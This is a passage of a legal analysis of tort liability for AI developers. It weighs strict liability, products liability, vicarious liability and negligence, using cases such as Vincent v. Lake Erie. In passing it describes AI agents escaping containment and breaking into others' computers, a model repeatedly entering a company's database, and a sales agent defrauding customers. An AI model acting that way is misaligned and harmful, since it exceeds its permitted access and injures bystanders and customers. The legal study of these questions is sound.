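When a careful developer injures an innocent bystander, one of them has to bear the loss. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people should pay for the harm they cause when they expose others to much greater risks than they face in return, however useful their activity is. Someone whose house lies under a flight path does not endanger the pilot, so the pilot should pay if the aircraft hits the house. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so if they collide, either should have to prove fault to recover from the other.

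This principle supports strict liability in the internal-testing case if the victim merely stores data on computers connected to the internet. It gives less support if the victim is a rival developer that runs similar tests. Several organisations reported failures to contain their agents in the summer of 2026, so one developer's agents could plausibly break into another's systems. A fault rule would be fair between two such developers.

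Fletcher's principle still protects a bystander who uses AI, because Fletcher compared the risks people impose on each other, not the benefits they receive. A patient who asks a chatbot to plan her meals does not expose the developer to a cyberattack. This might change if most people ran agents that occasionally broke into other people's computers, since the risks would then be more like those drivers impose on one another. In the hospital cases, the principle applies most clearly to the attacker, and it applies to the developer only if the model greatly increased the danger.

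Another fairness argument is that whoever profits from a dangerous activity should pay for the damage. The judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880) thought it "just and reasonable" that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the harm it causes. This argument is a little weaker for a patient who uses AI, because she also benefits from it. But a developer can spread the cost among its customers. A $1 billion judgment shared by a billion users would cost each of them a dollar, while the same loss could ruin the people who were hurt.

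The argument that developers should be strictly liable because they profit from AI does not apply to every developer. A nonprofit that publishes weights may earn nothing from them, and a government laboratory that tests agents has no profits. The argument would also extend strict liability to ordinary businesses. Bakers profit from their delivery vans, but they are not strictly liable for accidents that happen despite careful driving.

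Strict liability would make a developer pay for a patient's injury even if the developer behaved properly. Some people think this is unjust because only wrongdoers should have to pay. But the patient did nothing wrong either, and the developer chose to run the risk.

*Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910) shows that courts sometimes require payment for reasonable conduct. During a storm, a crew kept their ship tied to a dock, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. Minnesota's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A developer that tests agents on connected machines likewise gets the results while outsiders bear some of the danger. The comparison is imperfect because the crew deliberately kept the ship where it was damaging the dock, whereas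 the developer only creates a chance of harm.

Ramakrishnan believes both tort law and ordinary moral thought are divided on when fairness favors strict liability. He thinks that for enormous dangers, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm may matter far more than fairness between the parties to a lawsuit. He also points out that a liability rule can be unfair to people outside the case, for example by depriving them of tools they need to defend themselves.

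### Products liability and vicarious liability

A plaintiff can seek strict liability under products liability law without arguing that AI development is abnormally dangerous. The judge in *Garcia* ruled that a chatbot was a product, so products liability could apply to it. In one common type of design claim in California, a plaintiff who shows that a product's design was a substantial factor in her injury wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule makes the plaintiff's case easier to prove. Products liability also helps chatbot users, whom the Third Restatement's rule on abnormally dangerous activities may exclude because they sought a benefit from the chatbot.

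Products liability covers only models that someone sells or distributes commercially, so it excludes internal testing and a thief's use of stolen weights. It would also exclude Ramakrishnan's scenario of a foreign adversary intercepting a model on its way to a government safety test. Developers do sometimes move weights physically. OpenAI staff with armed guards have carried them to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. Publishing weights may count as commercial distribution if the developer does it to promote its other business, but probably not otherwise. If courts extended the doctrine to noncommercial publication, a hobbyist who built the model into a free program might become liable too.

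A claim about a product's design also focuses the jury on the finished product. In the hosted-model case, the attack might have succeeded because an employee ignored a warning, even though nothing was wrong with the model. Some states ask whether a product was less safe than its consumers would expect, a test that can disadvantage bystanders. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a company over fertilizer that the bombers had turned into explosive. A federal appeals court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By the same reasoning, a model that helps an attacker may be no less safe than its legitimate users expect.

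Vicarious liability would do more for people who lose money, such as a customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds. Ramakrishnan calls the lack of a negligence claim in such cases a remedial black hole. If the law treated the agent's conduct like an employee's fraud, the developer would have to pay even if it had been careful.

However, the fraud would have to fall within the agent's assigned work. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds a stranger over something unrelated, the fraud probably falls outside that work. A copy of a published model is not working for the developer. Courts would also struggle to decide whether a model had been negligent. They could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of human doctors, but if nearly all doctors used the model, courts would be comparing the model with itself.

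Vicarious liability could also encourage the wrong precautions. A developer might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, so that the model's behavior appeared careful, even if checking customers' identities would prevent more attacks.

Ramakrishnan would instead require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if people did them. In one of his examples, which closely resembles the Hugging Face break-in, a model repeatedly enters a company's database. It does no tangible damage, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law does not currently cover this, so he suggests borrowing a duty from the federal hacking statute. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee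 responsible. Such a duty would suit Hugging Face better than strict liability limited to physical harm, but the company would have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

A plaintiff can often combine these claims, and each covers something that the others may miss.

| Claim | What it can add | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Physical harm to bystanders from a careful developer's own operations, including internal tests | Lost money and copied data; probably also harm from published weights |
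| Products liability | Injuries to users from a defective commercial model, without proof that the activity is abnormally dangerous | Internal use, stolen weights and noncommercial publication |
| Vicarious liability, if courts extend it to AI agents | Fraud and similar wrongs by a careful developer's agent | Stolen or published copies, and conduct outside the agent's assigned work |
| Negligence with the malfunction rule | Careless storage, transfer or publication of weights; cheaper proof when a model clearly misbehaves | Harm despite reasonable care; no help from the malfunction rule when the model worked as designed |
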